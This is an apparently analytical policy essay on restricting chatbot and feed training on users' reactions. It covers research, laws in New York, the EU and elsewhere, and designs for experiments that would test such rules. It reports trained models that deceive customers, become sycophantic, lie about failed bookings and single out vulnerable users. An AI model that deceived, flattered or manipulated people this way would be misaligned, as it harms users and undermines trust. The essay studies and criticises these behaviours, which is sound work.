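| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to remain truthful. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts also increased in both models. The simulated customers saw the pitches but not the product descriptions, so, like the users who received false booking confirmations, they could not detect the lies and penalise them.

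El and Zou also tried a variant in which the model learned to predict the audience's comments as well. One of its pitches described a watch case as silicone, though the product description had not mentioned silicone. Disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts, an increase of 189 percent.

The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look more regular than it was. The 6.3 percent gain in sales comes from the simpler method, and the 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing comes from the variant with comments. The headline figures for elections also combine results from different models. In the table, Qwen's pitches became more deceptive without selling noticeably better, while Llama's posts became more popular and less deceptive. Some of the change may therefore come from training a model on its own messages, regardless of what the audience prefers. A comparison with models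 trained on randomly chosen messages would help to separate that effect from the effect of audience preferences.

Training increased sales to simulated customers. El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and these people preferred the one from a trained Llama model in 520 of 925 comparisons. A company would therefore have a commercial reason to use this kind of training, and a ban on RL might not stop it from doing so.

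### Learning from follow-up messages

It is less clear whether a restriction should cover users' follow-up messages. Someone who replies that an answer is too long has given feedback without clicking anything. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify users' messages in over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users retried an earlier request and included some feedback in about 26.5 percent of the messages, but expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25 percent.

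Jin and colleagues use this feedback to have a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer, then train the chatbot to prefer the rewrite to the original. Where a user gave no feedback, they use a summary of that person's past conversations. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model given the summary picks the best and worst for training. Such summaries resemble the user profiles that helped Williams and colleagues' chatbots single out vulnerable people. Jin and colleagues call both methods RL, although the rewriting method turns users' comments into preferred answers instead of numerical rewards.

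Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do not need a reward model at all. Their program takes an answer that the chatbot has already given and calculates how likely each word was. It then repeats the calculation with the user's next message added to the prompt:

signal for a word = log (probability with the next message ÷ probability without it)

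Suppose a user complains that the chatbot added an explanation when they wanted only "yes" or "no". Adding the complaint to the prompt might lower the probability of the explanation's first word from 0.6 to 0.15. The signal would be log(0.15/0.6), or about −1.4, so training would make that word less likely in similar conversations. An unrelated follow-up would barely change the probabilities, so it would have little effect on training.

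Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the method can be described either as an RL update or as the model imitating a better-informed version of itself. The two are equivalent on average. Under idealised assumptions, the method also maximises an unstated reward that represents what the user wants. Whether a ban on RL covered the method could therefore depend on which description a company chose.

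The method can improve a model using ordinary conversations. After training on 14,000 of them, one model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9 to 85.0 percent. The method can also adapt a model quickly to one person. In a test with a simulated user, the trained model's answers beat the original model's more than 85 percent of the time after 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, the model soon reversed its behaviour.

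Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could also teach a model to give misleading or unsafe answers, because the method does not distinguish good feedback from bad. A user who objects whenever a chatbot questions a conspiracy theory, for example, would be giving it bad feedback.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to limit what a model learns from each user message. The system splits the message into parts and sorts them by how they relate to the original request. A factual correction changes the model's default behaviour, while a request for an analogy from cooking teaches the model to offer one only where it seems relevant. Unclear, conflicting or unrelated comments have no positive effect on training.

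A regulator could make a similar distinction by letting companies train models on users' corrections but not on their approval. The two would be difficult to tell apart. Li and colleagues' system uses a frozen copy of the original model to classify users' reactions, so if that model already treated agreement as part of a good answer, it might classify a demand for agreement as a correction.

### Four possible wordings

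The table applies four possible bans to Meta's and OpenAI's cases and to the methods just described.

| Ban | Meta's AI characters | OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on user signals | No effect on the final RL recipe | Removes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward | Misses imitation; unclear for follow-up messages |
| Long-horizon training | No effect, because RL scores one reply at a time | Probably no effect | Misses imitation and follow-up messages |
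| All training on user signals | Stops predicted reactions from helping to select training examples | Removes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward | Covers imitation of what users prefer and follow-up messages |
| Choosing versions by engagement | Stops Meta from choosing versions and training methods as it did | Removes an important reason for the release | Does not affect how a model learns |

A ban on RL with user signals would clearly have changed how OpenAI trained its chatbot, but it might not have prevented the chatbot's sycophancy. OpenAI thinks several changes contributed, including ones meant to improve the chatbot's use of memory and newer data.

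A ban on long horizons would probably not have covered either case, and it could have obstructed OpenAI's proposed remedy of giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Such a ban may still be useful for feeds that plan over a session, but it would not address the best-documented problems with chatbots.

A ban on all training with user signals would cover much more, but it would have serious drawbacks. Companies could no longer learn from a user who pointed out a factual error, and Cursor could not train on programmers' responses to its code. Most large feeds would have to change completely, because they rank items by predicted clicks, likes or viewing time. Even under such a ban, Meta could have trained several chatbots on annotators' ratings and released the one that people used most.

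A rule against choosing versions by engagement would address that gap. It would also have affected the decision to release the sycophantic GPT-4o, because OpenAI's A/B tests measured side-by-side preferences and patterns of use as well as ratings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* relays a New York Times report that a version known internally as HH won the tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned against releasing it.

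But engagement tests also reveal failures, as they did with Meta's version 12. A compromise would let companies use engagement to reject a version but not to choose one. This would only partly solve the problem, because a company could still select for engagement by rejecting every version that had less of it. It might also discard a version that people used less because it had helped them. To avoid this, a rule would have to require some other measure of users' interests and let it outweigh engagement. The rule would also have to cover the choice of training method, which Meta based on the same tests.

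### Regulating conduct instead

Some people would regulate what products do to their users instead of how the models are trained. If a chatbot flatters a child into relying on it, the harm is the same whether the behaviour came from RL, imitation or a written instruction. The chatbots that argued covertly about basic income needed only an instruction, so no restriction on training would have covered them. A regulator can also test a chatbot's replies without access to the company's training data.

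This approach depends on recognising bad conduct, which standard tests often failed to detect in Williams and colleagues' chatbots. Bad conduct may be even harder to detect in a feed whose individual items all look harmless.

New York has adopted a detailed version of this approach for children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve features that chatbot operators may not provide to people under 18. These include flattery or sycophancy, claims to be human or to have a relationship with the user, unsolicited questions about the user's emotions, and encouragement of secrecy or self-harm. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

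The law does not restrict the training objective. The closest provision concerns outputs that "optimize user engagement" in ways that override the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company may still train for engagement if the chatbot's outputs do not override the guardrails and the chatbot does none of the other things on the list. The law directly addresses training only in its penalties, which let the attorney general ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

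If the users were minors, the list would cover some of the behaviour that Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned. It would clearly cover encouraging someone to take heroin, and agreeing with every political view would probably count as sycophancy. Lying about a failed booking is not clearly covered, because the provisions on deception mainly concern the chatbot's nature as a machine, though the attorney general could add other deceptive features by regulation. The law exempts chatbots that can discuss only customer service, so it would not apply to an airline's chatbot that pressed a distressed teenager to accept a voucher instead of a refund.

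Another provision limits the information a chatbot can use to target someone. It may not use what a minor revealed about their health, well-being or personal life in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. This would rule out user profiles like those in the therapy simulation, but not targeting based on clues within a conversation. The provision has no exception for safety, so a chatbot that learned on Monday that a teenager was thinking about self-harm could not use that information to be more careful on Wednesday.

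### Objections to New York's law

Critics say parts of the law are too vague. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The law does not define flattery or sycophancy, so an operator cannot be sure whether praise for a good essay would count. The attorney general could reduce the uncertainty by issuing more detailed rules, but the law takes effect only about two months after Hochul signed it.

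The law may also affect many adults. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that it can apply to general-purpose assistants and that every user will get the child's version until they prove they are an adult. The law's text supports this reading. With some exceptions, it covers generative AI systems that hold an ongoing conversation in natural language. An operator may provide the listed features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor, and the user's own statement is not enough.

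Age checks create a privacy risk. To limit this risk, the law requires operators to delete the information after the check, unless they need it to comply with another law. Operators must also offer more than one method, including at least one that either does not require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

Technology and business groups opposed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, replied that lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family says that interactions with ChatGPT led to his suicide. This is a strong argument for the provision on self-harm, but it gives less support to a ban on all flattery or on a chatbot expressing any personal opinion.

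Supporters have a better argument for the broader provisions, which is that a chatbot can encourage attachment without saying anything obviously dangerous. Brinsa cites a memo from the bill's sponsor about chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, which makes the users feel guilty and keeps them talking. Jim Steyer, who heads the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Levy the law was the strongest of its kind in the country. His group helped to develop the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, so it is not a neutral judge.

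### Other laws

New York's earlier law on social media feeds, the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act, comes closer to restricting the signal. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul presented the chatbot law as building on this Act. The Act limits feeds that select posts for minors using information about the user or their device, unless a parent consents. It therefore restricts the data used to choose what a child sees, whether or not the company uses RL, but it does not specify what objective companies should train on.

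California emphasizes the company's own safety process more. Levy reports that a law signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate those risks and undergo an independent audit. An auditor could ask whether training on users' reactions contributed to a risk, but Levy mentions no limit on the training itself. California also banned addictive social media features for users under 16.

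States can act under older laws too. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

The EU AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act separately bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances, with the same harm requirement.

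These provisions restrict the sale and use of a system, not the reward used to train it. They apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a regulator would not have to prove that a company had trained for it. It is less clear whether a technique is "purposefully" manipulative if a chatbot learned it by trial and error without anyone intending it. The requirement of significant harm would exclude much everyday flattery.

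The draft rules for human-like AI services that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 come closest to restricting the objective. They would forbid providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. They would also restrict the signal, because providers would generally need a user's separate consent before training on their conversations. But a company that trained a chatbot to increase return visits could argue that dependence was a side effect rather than a design goal.

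## What evidence would show that a restriction works

A company could obey any of these rules and leave its users no better off. To find out whether a restriction helps, researchers would have to train two versions of a system that differ only in the restriction, randomly assign people to each, and measure how those people change. Nobody appears to have published such a test, though companies and academics have already carried out most of its steps for other purposes.

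### A test that could fail

Researchers could test a ban on RL from user signals by training two policies from the same base model, each with a separate pool of users. The unrestricted policy trains on the first pool's reactions for several rounds, so it can build on whatever has worked. The restricted policy gets the same amount of training on conversations from the second pool, but paid annotators provide its reward. The pools have to be separate because the restricted policy would pick up the unrestricted policy's habits if it trained on that policy's conversations.

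The researchers then recruit new users and randomly assign each one to one of the policies for several months. They measure loneliness, reliance, opinions or regret before, during and after that period, with questions and tasks that were not used to train either policy. If a company had rewarded its chatbot for low scores on a loneliness questionnaire, a low score would no longer be good evidence that people were less lonely. The researchers also need to keep questioning people who stop using the system. Otherwise a policy that drove away its unhappiest users would appear to have made people happier.

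At the end, both groups move to the same policy, and the researchers measure them again. Any remaining difference must be in the people themselves, because everyone now gets the same treatment.

The researchers should publish in advance the smallest harm they think would justify a restriction. Without that figure, supporters of restriction could dismiss any null result by saying the test was too small, and opponents could dismiss any positive result as trivial. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploited tampering requires a comparison with users who cannot change. This design avoids that problem because both policies learn from ordinary people.

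If a company already trains on users' reactions, all its users are exposed to the unrestricted chatbot. An experiment would only move some of them to a restricted version, so it would avoid the ethical problem of deliberately exposing people to a harmful chatbot.

### Google's post-period method

The last step comes from advertising. Google wanted to know whether showing people more ads, or worse ones, taught them to ignore ads, an effect it called ads blindness. An ordinary A/B test could not answer this, because while one group sees more ads than the other, the number of clicks depends both on what is on the page and on how people have changed. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the effect of the page is usually much larger and varies with the season and with other changes to the site. They found it "basically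 impossible" to remove by statistical modelling.

Google solved this by adding a *post-period* after the A/B test. Both groups then saw the same advertisements, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what they had seen during the test. Google also compared the groups before the test to check that they were alike.

In the earlier example of calm and provocative items, users of the provocative feed click 80 percent of the time after ten steps, and users of the calm feed click 50 percent of the time. That gap combines the effect of the items with the effect of changes in the users. If both groups then see the provocative item, the first group clicks 80 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, and the whole gap comes from the change in users. If both groups see the calm item, everyone clicks 50 percent of the time, so the comparison doesn't reveal the change. The common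 policy therefore has to include material that would reveal a difference. It also has to be brief, because four showings of the provocative item would bring the second group up to 80 percent too.

A post-period gives no results until the test ends, and tests at Google could take months. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added another group of users, who normally saw the ordinary advertisements. Each day they picked a new random set of these users to see the experimental advertisements for that day only. On any given day, they could compare people who had seen the experimental advertisements for weeks with people seeing them for the first time.

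*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked determined whether they became more or less willing to click. These results led Google to change its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and later to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

This is good evidence that a deployed system can change its users' habits and that a company can measure the change. It also supports letting companies continue to train on users' reactions while they measure the effects, since Google corrected the problem without any restriction. But Google had a financial reason to correct it, because users who ignore advertisements bring in less money. A company would have no such reason to correct a chatbot that made people more dependent on it.

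### When the system remembers

The post-period is useful only if both groups get the same treatment during it, and a personalised system can prevent this, as the field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* shows. Between 1 and 5 a.m., a short-video platform showed some users clips of celebrities telling them to go to sleep. Their late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign, and their use remained higher for weeks after the clips stopped.

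The paper attributes the effect in those weeks mainly to the recommender. The clips revealed that some users liked celebrity content more than the system had estimated, so the system showed them more of it afterwards. Both groups had the same algorithm, but it had different records of them and gave them different feeds. A researcher who treated those weeks as a post-period might instead conclude that the clips had given people a new habit.

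Munro, Jones and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* that Google's daily comparison is also biased when a system personalises. They propose experiments that intervene in the personalisation, so that researchers can separate what users learned from what the system learned about them. So far they have tested these designs only in simulations.

For a chatbot, the simplest precaution is to move everyone to the same frozen model with an empty memory. A feed could show both groups the same list of items regardless of their history. Followed accounts are harder to handle because people choose them but the platform stores them, so researchers could measure the groups once with those accounts in place and once without them.

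### How long the test should last

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts, including people from 15 online platforms. They said that companies' tests typically last between three days and three months. Most participants thought that short tests usually get the direction of an effect right. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months.

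But the exceptions they listed include changes to the quality of content, which a restriction might cause. Facebook once turned off some of the quality measures in its ranking formula, including those aimed at clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube did the reverse and ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but was higher than the comparison group's after three months. A short test of a restriction could therefore exaggerate what the company would lose.

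Workshop participants also reported that changes in ranking can take about a month to produce half of their eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect builds smoothly at that rate, about 15 percent of it will have appeared by the end of a seven-day test and about 88 percent by the end of a three-month test.

These figures concern engagement, and user states may change at a different speed, as *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* suggests. At the first session, people found relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points out of 100 more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Over the same month, people's sadness at the end of conversations grew, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A one-day test would have shown that these versions were more engaging but missed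 the growing attachment.

Three months of exposure and a month of follow-up would be a reasonable minimum for a test. At least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes a nine-year experiment at Facebook based on a holdout group, a random set of users whom the company keeps out of its other experiments for comparison.

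### How many people it would take

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations (SD). The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, known as its power. An effect of 0.12 SD, which is what X's ranking algorithm had on political opinions, needs about 1,100 people per group.

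Harm to a small minority is much harder to detect. Suppose the unrestricted policy makes 2 percent of users lonelier by 0.5 SD, the same share that the simulated therapy chatbot singled out, and doesn't affect the rest. The average effect is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 SD, so the test needs about 157,000 people per group. If researchers can identify vulnerable people beforehand and test only them, *d* is 0.5 and about 63 people per group are enough.

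| Who takes part | Average effect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.01 SD | 157,000 |
| A selected group, half of whom are vulnerable | 0.25 SD | 251 |
| Only vulnerable people | 0.5 SD | 63 |

Researchers would have to screen about 6,300 users to find 126 vulnerable people, which is still far less work than following 314,000. The middle row shows that screening can be quite inaccurate and still be worthwhile. However, researchers can screen only for kinds of vulnerability they have thought of, and a system that learns from reactions might find another kind.

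A large platform has enough users for even the biggest of these tests. Pinterest's two-month test had around 12 million users in each group, but it measured visits, which Pinterest records for everyone. If only 5 percent of people answered a survey about loneliness, researchers would have to invite more than 3 million per group, and the people who had become most dependent might be more or less likely than others to reply.

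Asking people the same questions before the test reduces the number of people needed. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) shows that adjusting for users' earlier behaviour can make estimates more precise. If the correlation between people's answers before and after the test is ρ, the test needs 1 − ρ² times as many people. A correlation of 0.7 would cut 157,000 to about 80,000.

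Two training runs with the same reward can produce somewhat different chatbots, so comparing one restricted chatbot with one unrestricted chatbot cannot separate the effect of the restriction from chance variation between runs. Suppose the average effect on users varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01 SD. The formula then applies to training runs instead of people, and detecting a difference of 0.01 SD takes about 16 restricted and 16 unrestricted runs, however many users take part. Researchers could do this with a small recommender but probably not with a leading chatbot. Testing people already known to be vulnerable helps here too, because a difference of 0.5 SD would be detectable even if runs varied much more.

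### Two experiments that come close

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots that had learned from people's preferences with chatbots that had not. The researchers trained a small Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people had given two years earlier. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and another also learned what each person liked. Then 530 of the same people talked to both versions, the original model, and a model given a written description of the person it was talking to, without knowing which was which.

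Training made the chatbots more sycophantic by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale and more relationship-seeking by 0.63 points, as judged by another language model. People rated the trained versions 4 to 6 points higher out of 100 than the original and said they would pay 33 to 43 cents a week more for them. Part of this preference was for longer answers, but people still gave higher ratings to more sycophantic replies after the researchers adjusted for length.

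This experiment shows that training on real people's ratings can encourage flattery, which the GPT-4o episode could not establish because OpenAI had changed several things at once. But the session took 52 minutes on average and everyone used all four chatbots, so the experiment could not show whether any of them had a lasting effect on people.

*Neural steering vectors*, by many of the same researchers, has the opposite gap. It followed about 2,000 British adults through four weeks of daily conversations and measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact with established questionnaires. Relationship-seeking chatbots had no detectable effect on any of these. But for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed a worrying pattern of liking the chatbot less over time but growing sadder to leave it. The evidence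 for that figure is modest (p = 0.025, one-sided). Across all participants, 23 percent showed the pattern.

But the researchers set the chatbots' manner directly, without training them on reactions. Together, the two experiments make it plausible that training on ratings makes chatbots seek relationships, and that such chatbots make people attached. However, the increase in relationship-seeking from training in *PRISM-X* may be much smaller than the difference between the chatbots in the longer experiment. A direct test would have people use the *PRISM-X* chatbots for as long as the longer experiment lasted.

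### Measuring sycophancy without penalising tact

The test also needs a measure that distinguishes flattery from good manners. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, found that common measures count good manners as flattery. They used posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote other users' critical comments to acknowledge the poster's point of view while still finding the poster at fault. The verdict stayed the same in 98 percent of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher for "social sycophancy", which includes validation and a positive tone.

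Readers preferred the rewritten comments by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. This was just as true of readers who agreed that the poster was in the wrong, so they weren't simply rewarding comments that took their side. A restriction that made a chatbot brusque would count as a success on the usual measures, even though users would have lost something of value.

Isley and colleagues suggest a better measure of deference. They describe the same conflict to a chatbot twice, once as the user's own and once as a story about someone else, and compare how much blame it assigns:

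score = share of cases with less blame for the user + ½ × share of cases with equal blame

A score of 0.5 means that the chatbot does not favour the user, and a higher score means that it does. Three leading models scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56, so making a chatbot warmer can also make it more deferential. But when Claude reached its judgement first and then rewrote the answer more tactfully, the score was 0.48. A test of a restriction should therefore report tact and deference separately.

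Asking people about their own state has problems too, because someone who has come to rely on a chatbot may not mind the reliance or even notice it. Measuring behaviour can help. At the end of the four-week experiment, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. The 44 percent who did reported far more sadness at parting than the others. But people who had used the coldest version also said goodbye unusually often, and some of them felt worse afterwards. A goodbye may therefore reflect something other than attachment, so researchers would need several measures that can fail in different ways.

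### Testing with paired users

Researchers can look for targeting before they involve any people. They write two user profiles that differ in one trait, such as how much the person depends on the chatbot, and send the same message from both. The measure is

targeting gap = share of harmful replies to users with the trait − share to users without it

Researchers measure how much more often a chatbot gives harmful replies to some users than to others, and compare this gap between the restricted and unrestricted policies. They should count only harmful replies, because a good chatbot also treats people differently, for example by being more careful with someone in crisis.

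*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes a suitable method. Researchers set each simulated participant's expertise and resistance to persuasion separately, so they can change one and keep the other fixed. Because the participants are simulated, researchers can also instruct a model to behave worse than would be acceptable with real people.

The main difficulty is choosing the trait. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to use a favourite colour to decide whom to harm, and no outsider would think to test that. Someone with access to the training data could look for traits that predict high ratings for bad replies and test those.

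Simulated users also predict individuals' preferences poorly. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant in their experiment. It ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the real participants did on average. But when it held its own conversations, it picked the person's actual favourite only 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Paired tests can reveal that a policy treats some users worse, but not how many real users would be harmed.

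### Lost usefulness and permitted substitutes

A restriction that protects people could still be a bad idea if it makes the product much worse for everyone. Researchers should measure whether people complete their tasks, whether the answers are right and what people would give up to keep each version. In *PRISM-X*, training on everyone's ratings was worth about 33 cents a week to the average user. If a restriction removed that value and protected 2 percent of users, it would cost about $16.50 a week for each person protected. Some people would think that price worth paying to prevent serious dependence but not mild sadness. However, the bids were hypothetical, and people were partly bidding for flattery.

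The company's response also matters, because a ban on RL would leave it free to imitate the best-rated replies or to choose between versions by engagement. Such a ban might achieve little. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues trained chatbots directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without RL, and the chatbots still became more sycophantic.

The experiment therefore needs three groups:

| Group | How engineers may train and choose the policy |
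|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Any method |
| Strict | No use of users' reactions at any stage |
| Realistic | Any method that the proposed rule allows, with the aim of maximising engagement |

Comparing the unrestricted group with the strict group shows whether using people's reactions changes those people, and comparing it with the realistic group shows whether the rule would work. The engineers for the realistic group should try as hard as a company would to get around the rule, because a rule that works only when nobody tries this will not protect anyone for long.

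### Proof of compliance

Once a rule is in force, inspectors have to check that companies follow it. They cannot tell from a finished chatbot how a company trained it, so they would need the training records. These should show where each part of the reward came from, what data the reward models were trained on, how many future steps counted toward the reward, and why the company chose one version over another. The records should also cover rejected versions, because examining the chosen version alone would not show how it was selected.

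An inspector could pick a stretch of training at random, rerun it from the recorded data and check whether the result is close to the model the company saved. This would make the records harder to falsify. It would not detect indirect uses of the forbidden signal, such as engineers writing instructions for annotators after studying which replies kept people chatting.

Gilbert and colleagues proposed a standard document for such information in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A Reward Report states what a system optimises, why its designers chose that goal and what effects they expect, and the designers update it as the system changes. This would help an inspector compare intentions with results. But the company writes the report itself, so it isn't proof. A system like Cursor's, which can change every five hours, would need software to write most of the updates.

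Outside experts already test leading models, though usually for other dangers. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists the areas outsiders examined in GPT-5, including long-term autonomy, deception, laboratory work in biology and cyberattacks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR studied the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would pursue goals of their own. Neither exercise was designed to check whether a model's reward included users' reactions.

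Assessors with access to a company's training records from the inside could check what a model was rewarded for much more easily than someone who sees only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of work by an organisation that tests AI models for deception, includes a call for third parties to assess training runs, which is closer to what a restriction would require than testing finished models. Checking a restriction on feeds would require the same access at companies such as Meta, YouTube and Kuaishou.

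### New laws as natural experiments

Researchers could also learn from laws that take effect on a known date. They would compare the change in a place with the law to the change over the same period in a place without it:

effect = (after − before, with the law) − (after − before, without the law)

Subtracting the change in a place without the restriction from the change in a place with it removes trends that affect both, such as a new model that everyone starts using. New York's rules on chatbots for minors begin on 1 January 2027. Researchers could compare teenagers there with teenagers in other states, and 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds within New York. They would need to survey teenagers before that date, since nobody can reliably reconstruct afterwards how lonely they were.

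Unlike a study that assigns individuals at random, this kind of study can detect effects that spread from person to person, such as a change in what people write for one another, because the law applies to a whole state. But companies might change their chatbots early or for the whole country, which would make the law look useless even if it had worked everywhere. Age checks could alter which teenagers use the products, and some teenagers would claim to live in other states. Other states' laws may also take effect around the same time.

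New York's law limits what chatbots do, not how they are trained, so even a large improvement there would not show that restricting RL on users' reactions works. Such an improvement might instead suggest that legislators don't need to restrict the training.

### What each result would mean

The table assumes that the researchers have set the smallest harm worth preventing in advance and have trained each kind of policy several times.

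| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| The unrestricted group is worse off, and the difference remains under the common policy | The training changes people in a lasting way. This is the best evidence for a restriction. |
| The unrestricted group is worse off, but the difference disappears under the common policy | The harm lies in what the system shows or says. Rules on conduct might work as well as rules on training. |
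| People in the unrestricted group have changed for longer, but they welcomed the change beforehand and still do | The system influences people without clear harm. This counts against a broad restriction. |
| There is no difference, and the test was large enough to detect the agreed harm | The restriction does not achieve its purpose for this product. This counts against it. |
| There is no average difference, but people identified as vulnerable beforehand are worse off without the restriction | A rule that protects those people may be enough, if companies can recognise them without invading their privacy. |
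| The strict group is better off, but the realistic group is no better off than the unrestricted one | The training causes harm, but companies can get round the rule. It should cover more methods or the choice between versions. |
| The restricted groups are worse off | The restriction does harm, perhaps because the system no longer learns from users' complaints. This counts strongly against it. |
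| The restriction prevents harm but makes the product much less useful | A corrected objective or a narrower rule may be better. The choice depends on how serious the harm is. |
| Policies trained in the same way differ as much as restricted and unrestricted ones | The test is inconclusive, and the researchers need more training runs. |
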